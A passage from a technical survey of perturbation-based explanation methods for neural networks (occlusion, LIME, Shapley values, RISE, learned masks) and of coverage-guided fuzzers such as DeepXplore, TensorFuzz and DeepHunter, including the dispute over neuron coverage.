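Zhou and colleagues also removed more than one part at a time. Starting from a correctly classified scene, they repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. In a version that used objects outlined by people, 87% of the simplified bedrooms still contained the bed, but only 28% contained a wall and 21% a window. Of the simplified bookstores, 96% kept a bookcase. Because the deletions accumulate, the procedure can reveal reliance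 that a single moving square would miss. But it always deletes the least damaging segment next, so it finds one small set of objects that is enough for the network to recognize the scene, and other sets might have worked as well.

In *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks*, Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues (2014) measured how well occlusion finds whole objects in photographs. They used 50,000 ImageNet validation images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. As a baseline, they slid occlusion boxes of several sizes over a fixed grid, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done, and used the drops in score to choose a box. The share of objects that the baseline found with its first choice was 18 percentage points lower than their own method's.

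Bazzani and colleagues' method starts with small regions of the image, replaces each with the average colour of the training images and records the drop in score. It then repeatedly merges regions, favouring pairs that cause similar, large drops, look alike, are small or lie close together. With K starting regions, this takes about 2K forward passes, or roughly 20 seconds per image on a graphics card at the time. When they covered a region's exact shape instead of a rectangle around it, the network could still use the outline to recognise the object, so the score fell less.

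The sliding box's heatmaps may have been accurate about the classifier despite the box's weak result. According to *Hide-and-Seek* (2018), hiding regions of a trained network's input finds only the most distinctive parts of an object. If a classifier recognises a dog by its face, a heatmap that marks only the face accurately shows what the classifier relies on, but is a poor guide to where the dog ends.

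Bazzani and colleagues also found photographs in which hiding the object hardly lowered the score. One showed two golden retrievers, and when either dog was covered, the network could still recognise the other. In a photograph of a bald eagle, the score stayed high with the bird covered, most likely because the network had learned to associate the background colours with eagles.

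## 2015 to 2018: masking many parts at once

Hiding one part of an input at a time does not show that a model relies on parts that can replace each other, such as the two golden retrievers or the inputs of the OR function. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to hide many parts in the same run. A single run with half an image missing shows little about any one patch, so most of these methods combine the outputs of many runs into one score per feature.

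### When single removals stop adding up

Ancona and colleagues measured how well scores for individual features predict the effect of removing several features together. They say a set of scores satisfies "Sensitivity-n" if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when the tester removes those features together. Leave-one-out scores satisfy it for n = 1 by construction. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient as all the features rise together from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the feature's value. Its scores satisfy Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features.

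Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared satisfies the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For the OR function, for example, both scores must be 0 when n = 1 but add up to 1 when n = 2, which is impossible.

They then took a thousand inputs from each of several datasets, removed 100 random sets of features of each size, and compared the summed scores with the change in output. In every experiment, the correlation for one-feature occlusion fell steadily as the sets grew. Occlusion was better at identifying the few most important features, while Integrated Gradients better captured the effect of many features together. On an image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

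In a shallow network that classified film reviews, each word contributed almost independently of the others. All the methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every set size, so a leave-one-out test is enough for a model like this.

### Erasing words from text

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, began with single words and then searched for sets of words. Their score for a word is the relative rise in the model's loss when they erase it:

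importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. They averaged this over all test sentences containing the word, for three networks that rate the sentiment of film reviews. The most accurate was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the sentence in both directions and has gates controlling what information it keeps. Its score for "greatest" was 9.5, compared with 0.7 for a simple recurrent network without gates. For "disaster", the scores were 3.7 and 0.02.

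Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help the network focus on sentiment words. The formula may also account for part of the gap, because it divides by the original loss, which is tiny when a model is confident and correct. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 would be enough to produce the LSTM's score of 104 for "masterpiece".

Some words had negative scores. Erasing "revelatory" from "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" removed 90% of the loss, because the review is negative and the word had pushed the model towards a positive label. Other errors came from irony and from phrases such as "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Listing negative scores is a quick way to find the kinds of sentence that a model misclassifies.

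Li and colleagues also erased single dimensions from the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. In GloVe, a common set of these lists, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the model, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both, the retrained model did as well as before, so the task did not require dimension 31 even though the first model relied heavily on it.

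To find groups of words, they looked for the smallest set whose removal changes the model's answer. Their 870,000 hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a review of that length has about 10³⁶ possible sets, so they trained a second network to choose which words to remove. It received a reward of 1/|D| if removing |D| words changed the answer and nothing otherwise, with a penalty for scattered deletions. The sets it finds are small but may not be the smallest. For the LSTM, it had to erase more words than for a network with a separate memory, and it sometimes deleted passages about the wrong aspect of the hotel, such as the location when the rating concerned the rooms.

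### LIME: a linear fit to random masks

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaced the search with random sampling. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum:

1. Divide the input into features, such as words or superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels).
2. Draw a random mask by choosing how many features to keep and then which ones. Delete the other words, or turn the other superpixels grey.
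3. Run the model on the masked input and record the output f.
4. Repeat this N times, and give each mask the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit the formula g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d·z_d, where z_i is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if not, by minimising the sum of π × (f − g)² over all the masks.

The weights w₁ to w_d are the scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of features, often ten, then fits weights only for those.

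The OR function has four masks. Its output is 1 if the mask keeps A, B or both, and 0 if it keeps neither. If all four masks count equally, the best fit is 1/4 + A/2 + B/2, so each feature scores 1/2. But if σ, the width of the neighbourhood, is so small that the mask with neither feature has almost no weight, the remaining outputs are all 1 and both scores fall to nearly 0, as in a leave-one-out test. Whether LIME detects the redundancy can therefore depend on σ.

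Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they had limited to ten words per review, so they knew which words were important. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words for decision trees and logistic regression. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often had no effect.

They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It labelled animals as wolves whenever there was snow or a light background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Seeing the same photographs a second time could have caused some of that change.

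A LIME explanation takes N forward passes. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, but needed about ten minutes for Inception, a large image network. LIME can also fail because it uses a weighted sum to approximate the model. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single superpixel accounts for the label, and if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, no weighted sum will fit it well. The tester can at least measure the fit on the sampled masks and report it with the scores.

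### Shapley values and why they need 2ⁿ masks

LIME's result depends on a width that the tester has to choose. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, needs no width, but the tester still has to choose a replacement value. To calculate it, the tester replaces every feature, restores them one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from restoring it, taken over all possible orders.

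For the OR function with 0 as the replacement value, there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 1 and A adds nothing. Each feature's value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. (The earlier figure of 1/8 assumed that a hidden value was equally likely to be 0 or 1.)

With n features, the formula is

φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

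Here S runs over every set of features that does not include i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep their real values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show how removing one feature at a time can give a strange result. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so each gets a leave-one-out score of −3, as if it made the patient healthier. The Shapley formula averages each symptom's effect over both orders of adding them. The first symptom adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each gets 1, and the two add up to the patient's score of 2. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people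 to divide the credit, and their answers agreed better with Shapley values than with LIME's scores. This is evidence that people find the Shapley division natural, but it doesn't show that the division describes a model correctly.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ masks. Each output has a nonzero weight in the formula, so for an unknown model, any mask the tester skips could change the answer. At 1,000 passes a second, 20 features take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. They also point out that for a linear model with zero as the replacement value, one-feature occlusion gives the exact Shapley values, so n + 1 passes are enough.

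For other models, the tester can average over a random sample of orders. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of orders. The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√M, and halving it takes four times as many masks. In the OR example, A's contribution is 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so the typical error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

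Each new order needs n − 1 new masks, because the fully hidden and fully intact inputs are the same for every order. For a photograph with 49 patches, 10,000 orders take about 480,000 passes, or eight minutes at 1,000 passes a second. The exact calculation would take nearly 18,000 years at that rate. Sampling is still slow for a large set of photographs, and researchers later trained networks to predict Shapley values directly.

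### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's linear fit yields exact Shapley values if the masks have the right weights. For a mask that keeps k of n features, the weight is

π(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With ten features, a mask that keeps only one or all but one has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly full masks count most because they isolate the effect of single features. LIME, in contrast, gives nearly empty masks little weight because they are far from the original input.

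KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the fully hidden and fully intact inputs, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly at both. LIME's equal-weight fit to the OR function doesn't meet this condition, because it gives 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.25 at the intact input, where the output is 1. KernelSHAP fixes the constant at 0 and makes the two scores add up to 1, and the best fit within those limits is 1/2 for each score.

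Fitting over all the masks takes as many runs as the exact formula, so in practice the tester samples masks here too. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes an equivalent procedure that draws masks with probabilities proportional to the weights and then fits an ordinary regression. This has an advantage over sampling orders because every run helps to estimate all the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches on a decision tree with ten features and on another that used only 3 of 100 features. Regression with a penalty on large weights was much more accurate for the same number of runs. However, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross note that the penalty biases the scores, while the average over random orders is unbiased but can take thousands of runs.

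Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the proof does not specify what "missing" means, so Shapley values still depend on the replacement value.

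### RISE: averaging the masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dropped the regression and used a plain average. A pixel's score is the average output over the random masks that keep it:

score(pixel) = [1 / (N × p)] × Σ f(image × mask) × mask(pixel)

N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel, which Petsiuk and colleagues set to 1/2. They made each mask from a random 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarged it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropped it at a random position. The enlarged masks have soft edges, which avoids sharp outlines that might confuse the classifier. Covert and colleagues note that the score is an exact average only if we ignore the fractional values that the enlargement creates. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

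An input that the model ignores can still score above zero. If a model computes A OR B and ignores C, the average output is 1 when the mask keeps A, 1 when it keeps B, and 3/4 when it keeps C, so only the differences between scores are informative. Because the masks are a random sample, the scores of ignored pixels vary around a shared level, which can appear as specks in the heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues show several heatmaps with visible background noise and attribute it partly to sampling, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of methods for object detectors, calls the heatmaps "noise-free".

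One example in the RISE paper is a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The heatmaps showed that the network recognised only the white sheep and classified the black one as a cow, possibly because its training data had few black sheep. In another photograph, the evidence for "person" came mostly from one of two birds. RISE could find both errors using only the model's outputs.

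### Learned masks

Random masks spend many runs on combinations that reveal little. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead used gradients to improve a single mask step by step. The mask gives each pixel u a value m(u) between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (intact), and the search minimises

λ × Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(image blurred according to m)

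The first term keeps the blurred area small, and the second lowers the score for the chosen class. The reverse version looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high. In an image of two golden retrievers, the first version would have to blur both dogs, while the second could keep just one. Both answers are correct, because the first version finds what must be removed to make the network fail and the second finds what is enough for it to succeed.

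Without further constraints, the search produced masks that exploited quirks of the network. In one photograph, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky instead of hiding a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi learned a coarse 28×28 mask, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the mask slightly at random during the search. These measures make the masks more natural but add several settings for the tester to choose.

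The masks revealed unexpected cues, such as a spoon that mattered more than the jar of sauce when the network identified "chocolate sauce". Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs contained more spoons than jars. They also compared eyes with feet in 3,558 photographs of animals, and the eyes mattered more on average in each of the 76 classes. But the highest point of the heatmap fell on the right object only 37.5% of the time for the learned masks, compared with 44.5% for ordinary occlusion. The smallest sufficient deletion need not be centred on the object, and the method worked poorly on very small objects.

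Finding a mask takes 300 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. Fong and Vedaldi call the method model-agnostic, but the search requires gradients, so it does not work with a model that returns only outputs. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) describes a 2019 successor that fixes the mask's area in advance and looks for the mask of that size with the greatest effect. This removes the need to balance area against score.

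### Filling a patch with plausible values

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, still removed one patch at a time but changed what they put in its place. Their prediction difference analysis fills a 10×10 patch with random values that are likely given a narrow border of surrounding pixels. For each patch, the procedure draws ten fillings, runs the network on each and averages the ten probabilities. The patch's score is the change in log-odds:

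score = log₂ odds(intact image) − log₂ odds(average over fillings)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is about 3.2. Each pixel gets the average score of the patches that contain it.

In Zintgraf and colleagues' examples, the heatmaps followed the object more closely with these fillings than with fillings copied from the same position in other photographs. One reason is that a patch scores high only if it matters to the class and its surroundings do not predict it. This discounts redundant pixels and so helps find distinctive parts. But if the filling reproduces the original values, the score is zero even when the network relies on the patch. Realistic replacements became a larger concern later, partly because attackers could fool LIME and SHAP by detecting the unrealistic inputs these methods generate.

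Analysing one image on a graphics card took 20 minutes for the network AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG16, because each analysis needed about 462,000 passes through the network. A 10×10 patch has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions in a 224×224 image, and the method tried ten fillings at each position.

The table compares this with settings researchers used for the other methods, assuming 1,000 passes a second and counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

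| Method | Passes per explanation | Time for one input | Time for 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, 64 pixels wide, 8-pixel steps | 441 | 0.4 seconds | 6 hours |
| Learned mask | 300 forward and 300 backward | 0.9 seconds | 12.5 hours |
| LIME | 5,000 | 5 seconds | 2.9 days |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 4 to 8 seconds | 2.3 to 4.6 days |
| KernelSHAP, on handwritten digits | 50,000 | 50 seconds | 29 days |
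| Prediction difference analysis | About 462,000 | 7.7 minutes | 268 days |

### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers commonly judged heatmaps by comparing them with outlines that people had drawn around objects. An accurate heatmap would score lower on this check if, for example, the classifier recognised a car partly by the road. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that use only the model's own outputs.

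For the deletion score, the tester sets pixels to zero in order of importance, a few at a time, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under the curve. With a good heatmap, the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred start because pixels restored on a plain background can create false evidence, such as an oval region that might look like a balloon.

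The insertion and deletion scores can disagree. For a model that computes A OR B and ignores C, a heatmap that ranks the features A, C, B does as well on insertion as the correct ranking A, B, C, because restoring A alone brings the output to 1. It does worse on deletion, because the output stays at 1 until both A and B are removed, and this ranking removes B last.

Petsiuk and colleagues computed both scores on the ImageNet validation images. The methods they scored included Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps and needs only one forward and one partial backward pass.

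| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best result in every column, but it also used far more computation. On ResNet50 it ran 8,000 masks per image, while LIME ran 1,000 and the sliding square 441. The table therefore can't show how much of the lead came from the averaging rule rather than the extra runs. The deletion score also sets pixels to zero, as RISE does when it builds its heatmaps, which may favour RISE over methods that use other replacement values.

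## From 2017: fuzzers for neural networks

An occlusion test shows which parts of an input one decision depends on, while a fuzzer searches many altered inputs for a wrong decision. If covering a pedestrian's legs lowers the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.95 to 0.60, an occlusion test gives the legs a high score, but a fuzzer reports nothing because the model's answer is still right.

### The fuzzing loop

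A coverage-guided fuzzer for ordinary software keeps a collection of inputs, called the corpus, and repeats five steps:

1. Pick an input from the corpus as the seed.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a few bits.
3. Run the program on the mutant and record which parts of the code it executes.
4. If the program crashes or breaks some other rule, report the mutant as a failure.
5. If the mutant reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.

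The last step lets the fuzzer build on partial success. Suppose a program checks four bytes of its input one after another and crashes only if all four have particular values. Purely random inputs would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A fuzzer that sets one of the four bytes to a random value each time needs about 1,024 attempts to get the first byte right. That mutant reaches new code, the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it. If the fuzzer always mutates the newest input, it finds the crash after about 4,100 attempts.

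### Why neural networks are hard to fuzz

Code coverage gives a fuzzer almost no guidance on a neural network. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that a network runs as a series of matrix multiplications and simple operations on each number, and that most branches in the code depend on the size of the matrices. A network therefore tends to execute the same lines for two very different photographs. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. Every network reached 100% code coverage, although at most a third of its neurons (individual computing units) had produced a high output.

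Failures are also hard to recognise. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit doesn't crash but returns a label as usual. Test engineers call a way to tell right answers from wrong ones an oracle. People may have labelled the seeds, but a fuzzer produces far too many mutants to label by hand, and the seed's label may be wrong for a mutant because a mutation can change what the image shows.

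### DeepXplore: comparing several networks

Pei and colleagues avoided the need for labels by comparing networks trained for the same task. If two networks classify an image as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong. In place of code coverage they introduced neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

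DeepXplore does not mutate at random. It takes a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, picks one network j and a neuron n that no test has yet activated, and changes the image step by step to increase

Σ F_i(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

The sum runs over all the networks except j. F(x)[c] is a network's probability for class c, f_n(x) is the output of neuron n, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Increasing the total pushes network j away from the original answer while the others keep it, and pushes neuron n towards activation. Each step follows the gradient, so the tester needs access to the networks' internals. The search on a seed ends when the networks disagree.

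The tester can restrict the changes to ones a real camera might encounter. One setting only brightens or darkens the whole image. Another changes only one rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and a third adds tiny black patches that imitate dirt. The rectangle resembles Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, but DeepXplore does not have to try every position because it needs only one rectangle that makes the networks disagree. It uses the gradient to choose the pixel values inside. Such a rectangle exposes a weakness but does not show how much the model relied on the covered region, since the new pixels may themselves be evidence for the wrong class.

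The table shows how many disagreements DeepXplore found from 2,000 seeds per network. For the image networks, these counts come from lighting changes alone. The times show how long it took to find the first disagreement on a laptop with a graphics card, using the fastest step size tried.

| Task (three networks each) | Disagreements found per network | Time to the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 | 0.19 seconds |
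| ImageNet photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.06 seconds |
| Steering a car | 1,720 to 1,930 | 0.5 seconds |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | 789 to 1,253 | 0.16 seconds |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 | 7.65 seconds |

A driving network correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

Comparing networks cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. It also works poorly when the networks are nearly identical. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with altered versions of it. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find an input that the two networks classified differently. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, this is equivalent to about 1,500 forward passes across both networks. When the training sets differed by only one image, the search found no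 such input in 1,000 steps.

Pei and colleagues also tested whether the neuron-coverage term helped by running the search on 2,000 digit images with and without it, three times each. With the term, coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell each time, in one case from 871 to 776. They accept this drop because, by their measure, the failures became more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between each failing image and its seed, which shows that the images had changed more, not that the failures differed more from one another.

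### TensorFuzz: looking for unfamiliar activations

Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz stayed closer to the original fuzzing loop. It adds random noise to an image, or deletes, inserts or replaces a character in a text, and then compares the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce, with the sets it has already stored. If the nearest stored set is further away than a chosen distance L, the mutant counts as new coverage and joins the corpus.

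Almost any change to the input alters the activations slightly, so without the distance L nearly every mutant would count as new. The tester has to choose L and the layers to record. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from just the final layer's raw scores or the layer before it. TensorFuzz favours recent additions to the corpus when picking seeds.

The tester also supplies a rule that defines a failure. In the first experiment, the failure was NaN ("not a number"), a numerical error produced by operations such as dividing zero by zero. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula for its loss. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an image that did, while a random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. A gradient search would have had little to guide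 it, because there is no obvious measure of how close an ordinary number is to becoming NaN.

The second experiment tested quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Odena and Goodfellow reduced the numbers in a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then altered test images, changing each pixel's value by at most 0.4, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

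Rounding shifts the scores only slightly, so it is most likely to change the answer when the two leading classes are nearly tied. A fuzzer that alters an image until they nearly tie may have made it hard for the 32-bit version as well, so the 70% does not mean that quantisation ruined the classifier. The experiment shows that agreement on a test set, even a large one, is weak evidence that two versions will always agree.

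In the third experiment, the fuzzer altered the opening text given to a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In 24 hours it got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search. Both methods also made the model repeat words, so coverage guidance wasn't necessary to find that failure.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester who has only one network, and no simple rule such as "no NaN", can use metamorphic testing. It checks a relation between the outputs for two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for either. For example, the sine of 30 degrees must equal the sine of 150 degrees, so a calculator that gives different values for them has a fault.

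A small occlusion works in the same way. Covering a patch of sky in a street photograph should not change how the network labels the road sign. If the label changes from "stop sign" to "speed limit", at least one of the two labels is wrong, and a tester can detect the error without knowing the correct label. A sliding-square test with 625 positions therefore also provides up to 625 metamorphic tests, with no extra forward passes.

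The relation holds only while the object remains recognisable. When Zeiler and Fergus's square hid the Pomeranian's face, "tennis ball" was a reasonable answer, and a metamorphic test at that position would have raised a false alarm. The tests can also miss errors, since a network that labels every photograph "stop sign" would pass every test. A network that passes all 625 tests might still change its label if the square were another colour.

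### DeepHunter: mutations that should keep the label

*Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepHunter, a fuzzer that uses metamorphic testing. DeepHunter starts from images that the network classifies correctly and makes changes that should not affect the label. Four of the changes alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four alter the geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). If the prediction changes, DeepHunter reports an error.

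Small changes can add up to a large one over many rounds of mutation. A "6" that a fuzzer keeps rotating eventually becomes a "9". DeepHunter therefore allows only one geometric change between an original image and its descendants, but several changes to pixel values. Xie and colleagues chose this limit because, in their experience, repeated geometric changes tended to produce invalid images. The limit reduces false alarms but doesn't guarantee that every reported image still matches its original label.

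DeepHunter also schedules its seeds, and its preferred strategy is less likely to pick an image the more often the fuzzer has mutated it. This spreads the mutations over the corpus. To test the strategy, Xie and colleagues started from 500 images and ran 2,000 rounds of fuzzing on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. Each round took 0.24 seconds on average, so a run took about eight minutes.

| Seed selection | Guidance | Errors found |
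|---|---|---|
| Prefer seldom-used seeds | Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Uniformly random | Neuron coverage | 2,030 |
| Prefer recent seeds (TensorFuzz's rule) | Neuron coverage | 680 |
| Prefer recent seeds (DeepTest's rule) | Neuron coverage | 677 |
| Random testing | None | 390 |

DeepTest, an earlier system, applies metamorphic testing to driving software. The scheduling rule had a large effect when it favoured recent seeds, but the preferred strategy found only 3% more errors than picking seeds uniformly at random. The totals count failing images, many of which could be variants of one weakness, so the 2,096 errors may reflect fewer separate problems.

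Xie and colleagues also compared ways of measuring coverage. The most detailed one divides each neuron's normal output range into sections and counts how many the tests have reached. Fuzzing guided by this measure found 1,124 errors, about half as many as fuzzing guided by plain neuron coverage.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

DeepXplore and DeepHunter both aim to increase neuron coverage. Early critics objected that high coverage is too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and adds that failures can remain even after coverage reaches 100%. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the full set of 10,000 digit test images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons.

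Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues measured the coverage of eight networks on unaltered images. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, and 1% with 0.75, so a coverage figure means very little without its threshold.

In their main experiment, they checked whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more failures. They used two adversarial attacks, algorithms that search for a small change to an image that makes the network err. They gave each attack an extra term that rewards evenly spread activations, which usually increases coverage. They varied the term's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. For each network, attack and threshold, they then calculated the correlation between coverage and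 the share of images that fooled the network.

Only 2 of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), and both came from the same network under the same attack. The correlation was negative in 33 combinations. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and often pushed the predictions towards a few classes.

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a general goal, but it does not show that coverage itself hides failures. The added term and the attack both influence how the image is changed, so giving the term more weight can weaken the attack. As its weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%, which could produce a negative correlation even if coverage had no effect of its own. The results also varied by network. For ResNet56, a 56-layer image classifier, five of the eight correlations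 lay between 0.5 and 0.6. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and do not call neuron coverage useless.

The fuzzers' results, such as DeepHunter's 2,096 errors against 390 for random testing, are evidence for coverage, but they have other possible explanations. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that adversarial examples are so widespread that a search designed to find them will succeed with or without high coverage. The fuzzing loop may also help, because a fuzzer that keeps some of its mutants can build on earlier changes and move further from the original image. A fair control would keep just as many mutants but choose them at random. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Odena and Goodfellow describe such a control.

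Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question how both sides judge coverage. A test set of only adversarial images may find many failures and still leave ordinary inputs untested, so in their view a good coverage measure need not give it a high score. This argument supports using coverage to check how broadly someone has tested, but it offers little help to the designer of a fuzzer, which uses coverage to find failures.

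Other researchers have tried to improve the measure. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues take into account how important each part of the network is. A 2023 criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together.

Kim and colleagues show that NLC can fall when someone adds a test. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the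 result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so an engineer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

In ordinary software, an engineer can read an uncovered line and either write a test that reaches it or decide that it doesn't matter. Engineers can rarely do the same for an inactive neuron, because nobody specified what it should respond to. On present evidence, neuron coverage is at best a rough guide when searching for test inputs, and high coverage is no reason to consider a network well tested.

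### Fuzzers in 2026

New fuzzers still rely on coverage. *AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) changes how the fuzzer picks and mutates seeds. It builds a varied set of up to 100 seeds by repeatedly sampling 20 candidates and adding the one least like those already in the set. A generative network, trained to cause errors in the model under test with small changes, then produces the mutants. AdapFuzzer keeps those that increase neuron coverage, and it adjusts the generator when the mutants become too similar or too rarely cause errors.

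On the image classifier ResNet-50, AdapFuzzer produced 742 failing inputs on average, about twice as many as the best of four rival methods, but on VGG-16 it produced 20.5, while the rivals produced between 111 and 211. The paper's claim of overall superiority needs independent replication, because its coverage figure for VGG-16 is 35% in the text and 30.5% in the results table.

*MCM-DeepFuzz* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester choose among six coverage criteria and seven image operations. It also measures how sensitive each criterion is, and how the criterion's settings and the network's hidden layers affect that sensitivity. This could help a tester choose a criterion, but the comparison uses small networks that read handwritten digits. AdapFuzzer's test models, from LeNet to ResNet-50, are also old and small compared with the systems companies now deploy. Success on them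 is little evidence that the same coverage measures would be useful on a large language model.

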